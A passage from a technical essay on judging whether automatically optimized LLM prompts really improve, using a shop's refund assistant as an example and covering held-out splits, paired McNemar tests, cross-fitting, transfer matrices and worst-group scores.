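The scheme helps a developer work out what is wrong before running a search. If the shop's assistant breaks off in the middle of refund decisions, the developer should raise the length limit. But the three types don't cover everything. Most of GEPA's gain with GPT-6 on financial analysis came from describing the task more clearly, which doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

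### A good fixed prompt as a second baseline

Beating the unoptimized prompt means little if that prompt was a careless first draft. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) compared optimizers with ordinary fixed prompts that anyone could write in a minute. The comparison used multi-step arithmetic, with 30 training questions, 50 test questions and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. MAGE extends GEPA with a memory of earlier runs, a preference for short and safe prompts, and a judge that adjusts its own scoring.

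| Prompt | Test accuracy, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 62.4% |
| General instruction to reason step by step | 68.0% |
| Fixed reasoning prompt for arithmetic | 70.0% |
| GEPA | 34.0% |
| MAGE | 46.4% |

Singh lists training scores for only one GEPA run, in which accuracy rose from 33.3% to 40.0%. A developer who looked only at the training questions would have deployed the new prompt as an improvement. Singh attributes the loss to overfitting to a few similar failures among the 30 examples.

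One problem with this explanation is that the untouched prompt scored about 33% on the training questions in that run but 62% on the test questions, a difference Singh doesn't explain. If the optimized prompts ran under different conditions from the fixed ones, some of the 28-point loss didn't come from tuning. The loss also didn't recur elsewhere. On logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts averaged 79.2%, the same as the untouched prompt, and with the model Llama 3.1 8B, GEPA raised the arithmetic score from about 70% to 71.1%.

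The arithmetic prompt beat the untouched one by almost four questions out of 50 without using any training examples. That is a reason to try a fixed prompt first, however bad GEPA's result really was. But Singh started GEPA and MAGE from a plain instruction, so the comparison doesn't show what they could have added to the arithmetic prompt.

### How people judge prompts

A person usually decides when a prompt is good enough. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only 9% of agents used any automated optimization. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people without AI expertise try to design a chatbot's instructions. The participants worked by unsystematic trial and error and tended to treat one good reply as proof that an instruction worked. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) similarly warned that a single success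 is weak evidence that a model can do a task in general, especially if someone picked it for a demonstration.

Models have improved a lot since then, but repeatedly revising a prompt by reading its outputs is still unreliable. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people used a language model to label the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. They read the labels, revised the prompt and tried again, with no correct answers to check against. At the end, they labelled some tweets by hand. By those labels, only nine of the 20 had improved the model's accuracy after four or more rounds.

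DSPy's optimizer helped only sometimes, because the participants had checked so few labels. He and colleagues recommend starting with at least a small set of hand-labelled examples. The shop's 50 tickets are such a set, and choosing a prompt with them is much better than choosing by feel.

The problem is harder for product teams because they also have to decide what to test and how to score it. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from early 2025 with 19 people who build or assess products that run on language models. Twelve described "vibe checks", in which they try the product informally and see how it feels. Some teams tested only the "happy path", where users do what the designers expect. A slice drawn from such tests will resemble the designers' expectations more than deployment. One team saw nothing wrong with its training chatbot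 until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising.

The interviews also show that teams sometimes choose a metric for reasons unrelated to what it measures. One data scientist chose the F1 score because colleagues wanted a single number, even if they didn't know what F1 was. Another team chose groundedness, which measures whether the company's documents support an answer, because its members objected to it least. Developers and users can disagree about what counts as a success. In one test, an assistant did something only loosely related to a user's request, and the user was delighted, but the developers called it a bug.

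One of Singh's experiments combined a questionable metric with an unrepresentative slice. Before tuning, a phone assistant on a very small model used the taxi-booking tool for only one of 20 transport requests. After tuning, its score averaged 95%. But the grader accepted only the taxi tool for all 20 requests, so a prompt that always booked a taxi would have scored 100%. The grader would have failed an assistant that opened a map in response to one of the requests, "Navigate me to the hotel".

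Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable systems. The patronising chatbot supports their view, because nobody had written a test for a patronising tone. Informal checks are good for discovering a problem but poor for measuring how common it is or finding which of 40 prompts is least affected.

A score is also of little use if nobody has decided what to do with it. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning results into improvements. One asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, and no one answered. If the company would have released the product whatever its score, a high score can't have been the reason for the release.

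### Changes the operator can't see

An operator can usually tell when it has switched to a new model, but a change on the provider's side is harder to notice. Yang and Li ran one prompt on the same set of GPQA-Diamond questions twice, 48 hours apart, and the score fell from 0.873 to 0.650. Seventy-four questions scored worse and only six scored better, which is far too lopsided for chance. When they probed the service again later, the original behaviour had returned, and they concluded that the provider had temporarily changed how it ran the model.

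Yang and Li also used a gateway, a service that passes requests on to different companies' models. During outages, it sent some requests meant for GPT-6 to an unidentified substitute. They discovered this because they had recorded the model name returned with every reply, and they excluded the affected results. A shop that compared prompt A on Monday with prompt B on Wednesday could have mistaken either event for a difference between the prompts. Running both prompts on the same day makes the comparison fairer, but the model can still change after release.

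### When the slice deserves trust

With a better slice, relying on the top score is reasonable. Suppose the shop draws 800 conversations at random from last month's live traffic, covering every scenario, and has experienced employees grade the answers. It scores 40 candidate prompts on all of them, along with the untouched prompt for comparison. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 points. Under the assumptions used earlier for the refund tickets, the winner's score would be too high by only about 0.9 points. The slice also resembles recent deployment because it was drawn from live traffic.

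Extra caution can also lead to worse choices. Yang and Li compared two ways of choosing a prompt in 77 test decisions. Taking the prompt with the highest validation score succeeded in 47, while a more elaborate rule that fell back on the untouched prompt when in doubt succeeded in 37, mostly because it rejected tuned prompts that were better. In a smaller set of seven decisions, however, a different check that compared each candidate with the untouched prompt identified both collapsed prompts. Its one clear mistake came from a noisy validation score on a small set.

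Even in 800 random conversations, a scenario that makes up 1% of traffic, such as disputes with business customers, would appear about eight times, too few to judge how well a prompt handles it. Recorded conversations are also a poor test of anything after the first reply, because the customer's next message responds to the old prompt's reply. Random sampling also doesn't correct a flawed metric. If the employees grade only whether the refund decision is correct, the shop won't learn whether customers found the assistant rude.

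How much this matters depends on what the prompt controls. One engineer told van der Maden and colleagues that evaluation should be proportionate to the stakes. A new prompt for telling customers where their parcel is can go live based on its slice score, since the worst likely result is a confused customer who writes again. But a rule that sends out refund codes can cost the shop money before anyone reads the conversation.

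## Tests that separate a real gain from a lucky one

Before the shop lets a new prompt send out refund codes, it needs to know whether the prompt's gain on the 50 tickets would recur on new ones. Several tests can check this for tickets of the same kind, and they differ in how many graded tickets and model runs they need. A prompt that passes all of them may still fail on tickets about lost passwords or from business customers.

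### Why a fixed model needs separate test data

A prompt can overfit the texts it was tuned on, even though tuning doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) traces the problem to selection optimism, the bias that comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its performance on the same texts. The same bias affects researchers who choose among versions of a questionnaire.

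For labelling projects, they recommend dividing the human-labelled texts into three parts before tuning.

1. Explore, with 10–20% of the texts. The researcher reads the model's errors and revises the prompt freely.
2. Select, with 40–60%. The researcher scores a fixed list of candidates, picks the best and makes no further edits.
3. Evaluate, with 20–30%. The researcher scores the chosen prompt and reports the result.

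In the guide's running example, a model rates students' study goals for specificity. Its first ratings of ten conversations agreed poorly with the experts', at 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The disagreements showed that the model was also giving goals credit for being measurable and actionable. Revising the prompt eventually raised agreement to 0.89. Exploration is meant for repairs like this one, which should help with any conversation, but under the guide's rule a researcher must use fresh conversations to measure the agreement they publish.

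### A held-out test set, scored once

The simplest test is to freeze the winning prompt, score it once on tickets that played no part in tuning, and report the result, whatever it is. This leaves fewer tickets for choosing the prompt. If the shop divides its 50 tickets into 10, 25 and 15, and uses the 25 to choose the prompt and the 15 for the final score, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 8 points when choosing and over 10 for the final score.

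Scoring the test set only once takes discipline. A researcher's blog post, *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, warns that small changes over a long project can add up until the prompt fits the test set.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents can improve another agent's harness on four kinds of task, such as answering questions about office documents. The optimizing agent gets detailed results for the development tasks, only an average score for the validation tasks, and nothing for the test tasks. The test tasks aren't on the computer it works on, which prevents it from looking at them in a way that an instruction could not, though an instruction would be easier to set up. Once the agent submits a final harness, a server runs it on the test tasks three times and averages the scores.

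In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final harness's test score was below the best validation score from the search. We would expect about 81 if picking the best score didn't inflate it and the tasks in both sets were equally hard. Ursekar and colleagues can't tell whether the excess comes from selection or from harder test tasks. All runs on one benchmark share the same validation and test sets, so a single easy validation set could account for dozens of these results.

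### Looking at the test set more than once

Anthropic's *Empirical performance evaluations*, an older guide, advises developers to check prompts for overfitting on held-out examples. Anthropic now also offers hillclimb, a command for automatic tuning that includes a held-out split. It is part of the claude-api skill, a package of reference material that comes with Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Claude API skill*.

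The hillclimb command splits the examples into a training set and a test set, according to Huxiu's report of Lance Martin's account. Claude reads failures from the training set only, and the command scores both sets after every change. A copy of the skill's instructions, agentskill.sh's *claude-api*, calls the test score "the headline". If the training score rises while the test score stays flat, the prompt is probably overfitting. Martin gives the example of an optimizer that added a text-recognition tool because one benchmark question needed it, although no live request did.

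This arrangement exposes case patches well because Claude never reads the test failures. But selection optimism returns if the developer releases the version with the highest test score. Suppose the shop runs ten rounds with 25 tickets in the test part, and all ten prompts are equally good. If any two prompts get different results on 16% of tickets, as in the earlier examples, the best test score will be about 8.7 points too high on average. A third set that nobody scores until the end would avoid this.

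Evaluating repeatedly on the same test set does less harm when the set is as large as ImageNet's. For developers who need many evaluations, Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. Developers query the test set, or holdout, through a program that limits what each query reveals.

1. The developer submits a candidate, and the program scores it on both the training examples and the holdout.
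2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which the program blurs with random noise, it returns the training score. The developer learns almost nothing new about the holdout.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Candidates that haven't overfit use up little of the budget, so a large holdout can last through a very long search. The shop's ticket sets are too small for the method to be useful. With 50 tickets in each set and 80% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 8 points, so a method with a 4-point threshold would wrongly flag about 62% of sound prompts as overfit. With 5,000 tickets in each set, the standard error would be 0.8 points and false alarms would be very rare.

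### Comparing two prompts on the same tickets

A paired comparison runs the winner and the untouched prompt on the same tickets. Tickets that both prompts pass or both fail drop out, and only disagreements count. Let b be the number of tickets the new prompt fixes and c the number it breaks. If the prompts are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the chance of at least b fixes is:

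p = [C(b + c, b) + C(b + c, b + 1) + … + C(b + c, b + c)] / 2^(b + c)

C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items out of m. The calculation is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's test. Seven fixes and one break give p = 9/256, or 0.035, which is below the usual 5% threshold, but six fixes and two breaks give p = 0.145.

Many statistical tools replace this sum with a normal approximation, which can fail when disagreements are few. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives an example with three disagreements, all of them fixes. Under the approximation, this result passes as an improvement, although equally good prompts would produce it one time in eight.

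The number of tickets the shop needs to collect depends on the size of the gain it wants to detect. Suppose it wants a two-sided test with 80% power to detect a 3-point gain at the 5% significance level. This test would detect a real 3-point gain 80% of the time and, when there is no difference, wrongly report one 5% of the time.

For each ticket, the difference between the prompts is +1 for a fix, −1 for a break and 0 otherwise. If the prompts disagree on a share d of tickets and the true gain is g, this difference has a variance of d − g². The gain has to be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the power), which gives:

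n = 2.80² × (d − g²) / g²

With disagreement on 10% of tickets, n is 7.84 × 0.0991 / 0.0009, or about 860 tickets. If the shop tests each prompt on separate tickets instead, the variances of the two scores add to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 at 80% accuracy, and the shop needs about 2,800 tickets for each prompt. The table gives approximate numbers for other gains.

| True gain | Paired, 10% disagreement | Paired, 16% disagreement | Unpaired, per prompt |
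|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,130 | 6,270 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,390 | 2,800 |
| 5 points | 310 | 490 | 1,000 |

Pairing helps because it removes the effect of differences in ticket difficulty, which dominates an ordinary score. It doesn't remove selection optimism, because if the shop chose the winner on the same tickets, some of the fixes will be the lucky ones that made it the winner. Bad examples also waste part of the sample. Martin warns that popular evaluation sets often include ambiguous tasks that no model can get right, and a task that both prompts always fail doesn't help compare them.

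### Repeating the whole search

A paired test evaluates one finished prompt. To find out whether an optimizer is worth using, a developer has to run the whole search several times with different random seeds, preferably with different training examples too, and score each resulting prompt on held-out tickets. Five searches, each with 40 candidates and 50 tickets, would take 10,000 replies, compared with 2,000 for one search.

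Results can vary a lot from one search to the next. Ursekar and colleagues ran each optimizing agent three times per task and measured the gain as a share of the room above the starting harness's score:

normalized gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On questions about office documents, Claude Opus 5, working through a coding program called OpenCode, had an average gain of 0.63 (standard error 0.02). GPT-5.6 Terra, working through OpenAI's Codex, averaged 0.21 (standard error 0.15). With only three runs, the 95% interval for that average is about −0.4 to 0.9. A developer who ran this optimizer once could have concluded that it was excellent or useless.

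Repeating the search is less informative if every run uses the same slice, because the resulting prompts can agree closely by fitting the same peculiar tickets. An operator also deploys one prompt, not the average of several. If the operator picks the best of five prompts by test score, it needs new tickets to measure how good that prompt is.

### Getting more out of the same tickets

Cross-fitting uses every ticket both to choose a prompt and to test one. The shop splits its 50 tickets into halves, picks the best of its 40 prompts on one half, and scores that prompt and the original prompt on the other half. It then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two gains. If the shop has already run every prompt on all 50 tickets, it doesn't need to generate any new replies.

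Under the earlier assumptions about the shop's 40 prompts, a winner picked on 25 tickets leads the average candidate by about 13 points on the half used to pick it and 1.4 points on the other half. A winner picked on all 50 has a real lead of 1.9 points, so cross-fitting slightly underestimates the prompt the shop would release. Noise is a bigger limitation, since the estimated gain over the untouched prompt has a standard error of about 5.7 points. The halves also have to stay separate while the optimizer writes prompts. If it has used failures from all 50 tickets, the shop must rerun it separately on each half.

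Fang and colleagues note that nested cross-validation, a related method, helps less with prompts than with trained models. Training on a different split of the data produces a different model, but a fixed prompt normally gives the same answer to a text whichever part the text is in. The chosen prompt can still differ between halves, which is why cross-fitting gives a fairer estimate than the winning score.

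Shrinkage pulls the winner's score towards the candidates' average, without a split or new tickets. Zhu and colleagues did this with the retention gains of the chatbot Ash. How far to pull the score depends on how much of the spread in scores is noise. If two typical candidates score differently on a share d of n tickets, the standard error of each candidate's score is roughly √(d / 2n), or 4 points for the shop. The shop's scores have a variance of 20, so subtracting the noise variance of 4² leaves a variance of 4 from real differences between candidates.

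That is a small difference between two larger numbers, and 40 scores aren't enough to estimate it well. Even if the scores are independent, the 95% interval for their variance runs from about 13 to 33. The real variance could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 17, and the winner's real lead could be anywhere from 0 to 5 points, compared with an apparent lead of 9.7. Shrinkage also can't correct for case patches.

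Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, correct the confidence interval instead of the score. A simple way to get a valid interval for the winner is to divide the 5% error allowance equally among all the candidates. For the best of 40 prompts, which scored 90% on 50 tickets, this widens the interval from 82–98% to roughly 76–100%. Their method narrows it by concentrating on candidates that had a realistic chance of winning. If one prompt is far ahead of the rest, the result is close to the ordinary interval. The shop's 40 scores are too close together for this to help much. The correction also assumes that the developer didn't use the scored tickets to write the prompts.

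### When an inflated score makes a test too strict

Reusing old data can also lead an operator to reject a good change, as Chen and Li showed in November 2026. They consider a company that scores several models on one set of examples, keeps the winner and then trains an update. To test the update on new examples, the company has to run both the winner and the update. On the old examples, it already has the winner's results and needs to run only the update. With 256 runs, it can therefore compare the two on 256 old examples but only 128 new ones.

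The winner was probably lucky on the old examples, and the update usually inherits only part of that luck:

measured gain = true gain + update's luck − winner's luck

In experiments with fine-tuned versions of two small open models, the winners' scores were 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on average, depending on the study. Reuse understated the updates' gains by 1.1 to 1.8 points. The same effect could cause lock-in during Hu and Tang's tuning loops.

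Chen and Li proved that McNemar's exact test on the old examples, with or without new ones added, approves a useless or harmful update at most 5% of the time, under these conditions:

- The examples are independent draws from one source, and any new ones come from the same source.
- Each result is a pass or a fail, and the grading rule never changes.
- The company kept the version with the highest score and settled ties by a fixed rule.
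- It fixed the method and data for the update without using the old examples.

An ordinary prompt optimizer breaks the last condition because it rewrites the prompt to fix failures on the slice. The new prompt's score can then be inflated too, so the guarantee no longer holds. But the shop could use the test when its provider releases a new model, by running the winning prompt with that model on the 50 old tickets and comparing the results with the saved ones.

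Reusing old examples helps mainly with larger improvements. When the budget equals the number of old examples, Chen and Li's approximation favours reuse only if the loss from the winner's luck is below about 29% of the true gain. For a 3-point gain, that limit is 0.9 points, which is less than the typical loss in their experiments. For a 6-point gain, it is 1.8 points.

Of 112 beneficial updates from earlier experiments, the test that reused examples approved 99 and the test that used only new examples approved 86. Two later studies also included updates from training methods likely to do harm, and the two tests performed about equally in them. The test that reused examples approved 48 of the 56 updates from the good method and one of the 56 from the others, which did improve accuracy. The test that used only new examples approved 49 from the good method and none from the others.

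### What 50 tickets can still show

An operator that has only 50 tickets, and has already used them all to choose among 40 prompts, can still recognise a very large gain. It can allow for the 40 comparisons by requiring a p-value of at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. Ten tickets fixed and none broken give a p-value of 1/1,024, which is just low enough. A correction to the answer format, like ESPO's on grade-school mathematics, would pass easily. But if the untouched prompt already handles 40 of the tickets, the winner needs a perfect score to pass. Any such result counts only if the developer wrote all 40 prompts without looking at the tickets.

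Later improvements are harder to prove on the same tickets. If the current prompt passes 45 of the 50, a new version can fix at most five. Five fixes and no breaks give p = 1/32, which passes at the 5% level, but a single break raises p to 7/64. The shop can stop testing as soon as the new version breaks one ticket, because no later result could make it pass. Chen and Li use the same reasoning to stop tests early. On a task of classifying bank customers' messages, their method skipped 65% to 71% of the planned runs for updates from the harmful methods without changing any decision.

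If the tuned prompt breaks none of fifty fresh tickets, the shop can be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than 6% of all refund tickets, which is enough to rule out a disaster. An employee can also quickly read a handful of disagreements and see whether each fix came from a sensible refund policy or from a rule about vases.

To detect a gain of a few points, the shop needs many more tickets, but it doesn't have to grade them all. When the assistant only decides whether to refund, two prompts that produce the same decision on a ticket are either both right or both wrong, so an employee has to judge only the tickets on which they differ. If they differ on 10% of tickets, the employee judges about 86 of the 860 in the earlier calculation, which takes roughly three hours at two minutes each.

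## Tests that reveal failure outside the slice

Even testing on 860 fresh refund tickets can't show how the shop's new prompt handles a lost password, because those tickets come from the same source as the 50 the shop used to tune it. To find this kind of failure, the shop has to test on cases chosen to differ from the slice, such as a new scenario, a harder ticket or a different format.

### Holding out whole scenarios

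The simplest such test splits the data by scenario instead of by ticket. The shop tunes the prompt on four scenarios and tests it on the fifth, then repeats the tuning until it has left out each scenario once. Scenarios that share a policy, as refunds and damaged goods do, should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test will be easier than handling a truly new scenario.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used this design with topics in place of scenarios. They used GEPA to tune an agent that searches a fixed collection of articles and writes reports with citations. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the citations supported the report, and a wrong answer scored zero. They trained on 24 tasks, validated on 24 and tested on 500, with no topic in more than one set.

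| Run | Gain in validation | Gain on test topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

Tuning helped on unseen topics every time, but validation overstated the gain by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing a winner on a small validation set with a noisy grader. Memorisation seems an unlikely explanation. Nearly half of the winning prompt from run 1 consisted of training questions with their answers, yet the prompt gained only 0.090 on those same questions, about as much as on new topics. The answers are also unlikely to have raised the validation score, because the validation topics differed from the training topics.

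Testing on new topics also exposed a harmful set-up that the validation score did not reveal. When the optimizer received one overall score instead of separate comments on each aspect of the citations, the validation score rose by 0.040, but the score on the new topics fell by 0.021. Both figures are averages of only two runs.

An average gain can hide losses on individual topics. In run 1, the tuned prompt did worse than the original on 80 of the 254 test topics. All the topics used the same tools, articles and grading, so this test resembles a change of product (vases to laptops) more than a change of task (refunds to passwords).

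### A matrix of prompts and scenarios

A transfer matrix shows which scenarios a prompt helps and which it harms. The shop tunes a separate prompt on each scenario, then tests these prompts and the untuned one on fresh tickets from every scenario. The table shows invented percentages of tickets handled correctly. The average assumes that refunds make up 30% of traffic, damaged goods 15%, late parcels 35%, passwords 18% and business customers 2%.

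| Tuned on | Refunds | Damaged goods | Late parcels | Passwords | Business | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untouched) | 80 | 78 | 88 | 90 | 70 | 84.1 | 70 |
| Refunds | 90 | 84 | 82 | 76 | 52 | 83.0 | 52 |
| Damaged goods | 86 | 88 | 86 | 88 | 66 | 86.3 | 66 |
| Late parcels | 78 | 77 | 93 | 89 | 69 | 84.9 | 69 |
| Passwords | 79 | 76 | 87 | 95 | 71 | 84.1 | 71 |
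| Business | 83 | 80 | 85 | 86 | 84 | 83.8 | 80 |

To measure score loss, the shop should compare each prompt with the untouched one in the same column. The damaged-goods prompt scores 88% on its own scenario and 66% with business customers, a fall of 22 points. Harder tickets account for 8 of those points, since the untouched prompt also falls, from 78% to 70%. Another 10 are the tuned prompt's gain on damaged goods, and the last 4 are how far it scores below the untouched prompt with business customers. The refund prompt falls by only 8 points between refunds and late parcels, but it scores 6 points below the untouched prompt on late parcels.

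The ranking of the prompts changes too. The refund prompt comes first on refunds and last on passwords and business customers. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is −0.77 between the refund and password columns. In this example, a shop that picked the prompt that ranked first on refunds would do worse on passwords than if it had picked at random.

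On live traffic, the refund prompt would do about a percentage point worse than the untouched one, and the damaged-goods prompt would be the best single choice. If the shop could reliably sort messages by scenario before answering them, it could use each prompt only on its own scenario and handle 91.5% of traffic correctly.

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) includes a matrix for the small model Qwen3-8B across four tasks: multi-step question answering (HotpotQA), following precise instructions (IFBench), fact-checking (HoVer) and protecting private information (PUPA).

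| Tuned on | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.3 | 81.1 | 10.0 | 46.6 |
| IFBench | 6.4 | 86.7 | 12.0 | 52.5 |
| HoVer | 4.4 | 76.7 | 64.0 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 3.4 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 70.4 |
| Each task, with ordinary GEPA | 77.0 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 62.1 |

Every prompt was best on its own task, and some were useless on others. A score of zero on fact-checking is worse than guessing, which suggests the model answered in the wrong format. But the HotpotQA prompt did better on IFBench than the prompt ordinary GEPA tuned for that benchmark. The matrix has no row for an untuned prompt, so it can't show how much of the poor performance came from tuning.

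### How many tickets and how many scenarios

Suppose a prompt handles 85% of refund tickets but only 75% of password tickets. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the shop needs this many tickets from each scenario:

n = 2.80² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 247

A matrix of six prompts and five scenarios would therefore take about 1,250 graded tickets and 7,500 replies. Comparing a tuned prompt with the untouched one needs fewer tickets because both can answer the same ones. If their results differ on 16% of tickets, about 120 tickets per scenario are enough to detect a 10-point loss.

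Popular benchmarks are often smaller than this. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench has 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, according to *Divergent Paths* (2026). With one run per task, comparing two sets of 50 tasks would reliably detect only falls of at least about 22 points, and comparing two sets of 114 would detect only falls of at least about 15. Agents are also inconsistent. In *Divergent Paths*, three models made 50 attempts at each of 200 of these tasks, and each model had both successes and failures on 94 to 123 of them. Running each task several times reduces the error from this inconsistency, but not the error from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

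The number of scenarios limits the conclusions even more. Suppose the shop measures a prompt's accuracy almost perfectly in five scenarios and the five results have a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% margin for the average over new scenarios is:

margin = 2.78 × 10 / √5 ≈ 12 points

The 2.78 comes from the t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from only five results. More tickets can't narrow this margin, because the variation comes from real differences between the scenarios. An average of 76% in the five scenarios is consistent with an average anywhere from 64% to 88% across new ones. For a single new scenario, the margin is about 30 points. The shop would need about 18 scenarios to estimate the average to within 5 points.

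Even these margins are optimistic. The formula assumes that the five scenarios are a random sample of those the assistant will handle, but they are the ones someone at the shop thought of.

### Harder, reworded and reformatted cases

A shop with no new scenarios can alter its existing tickets, for example by making them harder. Fu and colleagues did this when they tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested the prompts on puzzles with five and seven. The shop could turn a refund ticket for one vase into a ticket for three items and a voucher. Adding one complication at a time makes it easier to tell which one caused a failure, but an employee has to supply the right decision for each new version.

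Rewording a ticket without changing the right decision needs no new grading. The shop can simply check whether the assistant's decision stays the same:

flip rate = share of reworded versions whose answer differs from the original answer

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani et al., 2026) measured flip rates on medical-record tasks by rewording the prompt rather than the records. With Llama 3 70B, prompts of similar accuracy had very different flip rates. The researchers then ran two versions of an optimizer on three models and three tasks, one aiming only for accuracy and the other weighting accuracy and stability equally.

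Adding stability lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations, and the average fell from 20.8% to 13.4%. Average accuracy also fell, from 71.7% to 68.0%. A low flip rate can mislead, because a prompt that always produces "yes" has a flip rate of zero. The largest improvement in stability was on a yes-or-no question about whether a patient's chart supported an instruction. Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%, about what guessing would achieve if both answers were equally common. The experiments used only 50 examples per task and three runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

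Changing the format tests for shortcuts that a whole benchmark shares. *Bad Genius* gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. When one of these documents states a unit, such as millions of dollars, a table begins on the next non-blank line 95.2% of the time. A harness that always looks for units just above the table will do well on held-out questions too, but it may fail on documents with another layout. To detect this, the test keeps every question and answer, changes the format and compares:

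gain lost = (tuned − original in the old format) − (tuned − original in the new format)

Both harnesses have to run in both formats, since the new format may be harder. In a test on 21 software tasks, rearranging the bug reports and the tools' output cut one harness's gain from 8.57 to 3.81 points. With five runs per task, the gain fell from nine extra successes in 105 runs to four. A harness tuned with CHASE, the paper's own method, kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points, but CHASE had already used that format change as a constraint during tuning, so the comparison favours it.

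### Worst-group scores

An average can rise while one group of customers gets worse service, so some developers judge a prompt by its score on the group it handles worst, called the worst-group score. This score also has problems. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared an original prompt with prompts from several optimizers and with one-line edits that made it stricter or more lenient, using balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases.

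| Task | Groups | Prompts | Largest worst-group gain | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 8 identities | 36 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Contradictions (MultiNLI) | 10 genres | 33 | 3.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Multilingual toxicity | 6 languages | 20 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points |

The last column gives the average gain the best prompt would have if none were really better than the original. Only the MultiNLI gain was clearly larger than chance would produce. The best of 20 prompts would gain 3.4 points or more on multilingual toxicity about 13% of the time by luck alone.

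The worst-group gain can also hide a real improvement. One GEPA prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, the worst language at first, from 72.1% to 78.2%. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, perhaps by chance, and became the worst language. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, although Amharic had gained 6.1. With the GEPA prompt, the model caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, compared with 76% for the best one-line edit at about the same false-alarm rate, so it hadn't just become stricter. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting both the worst-group gain and the gain for the group that started out worst.

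They also checked whether the optimizers had discarded better prompts. Over 12 runs on multilingual toxicity, the candidate that did best on the test data scored an average of 0.021 higher than the optimizer's chosen prompt. Cross-fitting, which removes the bias from selecting and scoring a candidate on the same data, reduced this apparent missed gain to −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.011.

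Dividing a test set into more groups makes real gains harder to detect. On the whole MultiNLI test set, 17 of 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the original. When Marchenko and Somov split the same examples into ten random groups and compared worst-group scores, typically none of the prompts were significantly better. A shop with 250 tickets would learn little from splitting them among ten kinds of customer, and may not be able to tell which group is worst. On CivilComments, the lowest-scoring group stayed the lowest in fewer than half of the random resamples of the data.

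### Tuning for the worst case

An optimizer can aim for reliability directly by searching for the prompt with the best worst-case score:

choose the prompt c that maximises the minimum, over all mixes Q in a set U, of c's expected score on Q

The set U contains every mix of inputs the operator wants to prepare for. If U includes every possible mix of the shop's five scenarios, a prompt's worst case is its lowest score in the matrix. The shop would then choose the business prompt, which never scores below 80%. But on current traffic, that prompt averages 2.5 points less than the damaged-goods prompt.

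In 1,000 conversations, the business prompt would handle about four more business cases correctly and about 28 fewer of the others. This is worthwhile only if a mistake with a business customer costs the shop at least eight times as much as any other mistake. A smaller U makes the choice less cautious. If messages from business customers replaced some of those about late parcels, the damaged-goods prompt would remain the better choice until business customers made up about 15% of traffic.

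Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, built an optimizer on this principle by modifying InstructZero, an earlier method that maximises the ordinary average. Average accuracy across 32 short tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks, stayed at 100% on eight and fell on six, including drops of 11 points on antonyms and 10 on counting objects. Li notes that the theory predicts a small loss under ordinary conditions in return for better worst-case results.

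The experiment supports the method as a way to raise average accuracy, but gives little sign that it protects the weakest tasks. The lowest accuracy on any task was 15% with both methods. Of the ten tasks on which InstructZero scored about 50% or less, five improved and five got worse. The abstract reports 85–90% accuracy for rewriting text in a formal style, but the task-by-task results give 68%.

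### Model-written scenarios

A language model can quickly write hundreds of test conversations, including situations that the shop has rarely or never recorded. Several studies suggest that model-written cases can be good substitutes for human-written ones. *Syn-STARTS* (2025) generated descriptions of injured patients for emergency triage, and three clinical experts couldn't tell them from expert-written cases. Models' accuracies on the two sets correlated at 0.92. However, the expert-written cases were also invented, so these results don't show how well either set represents real patients.

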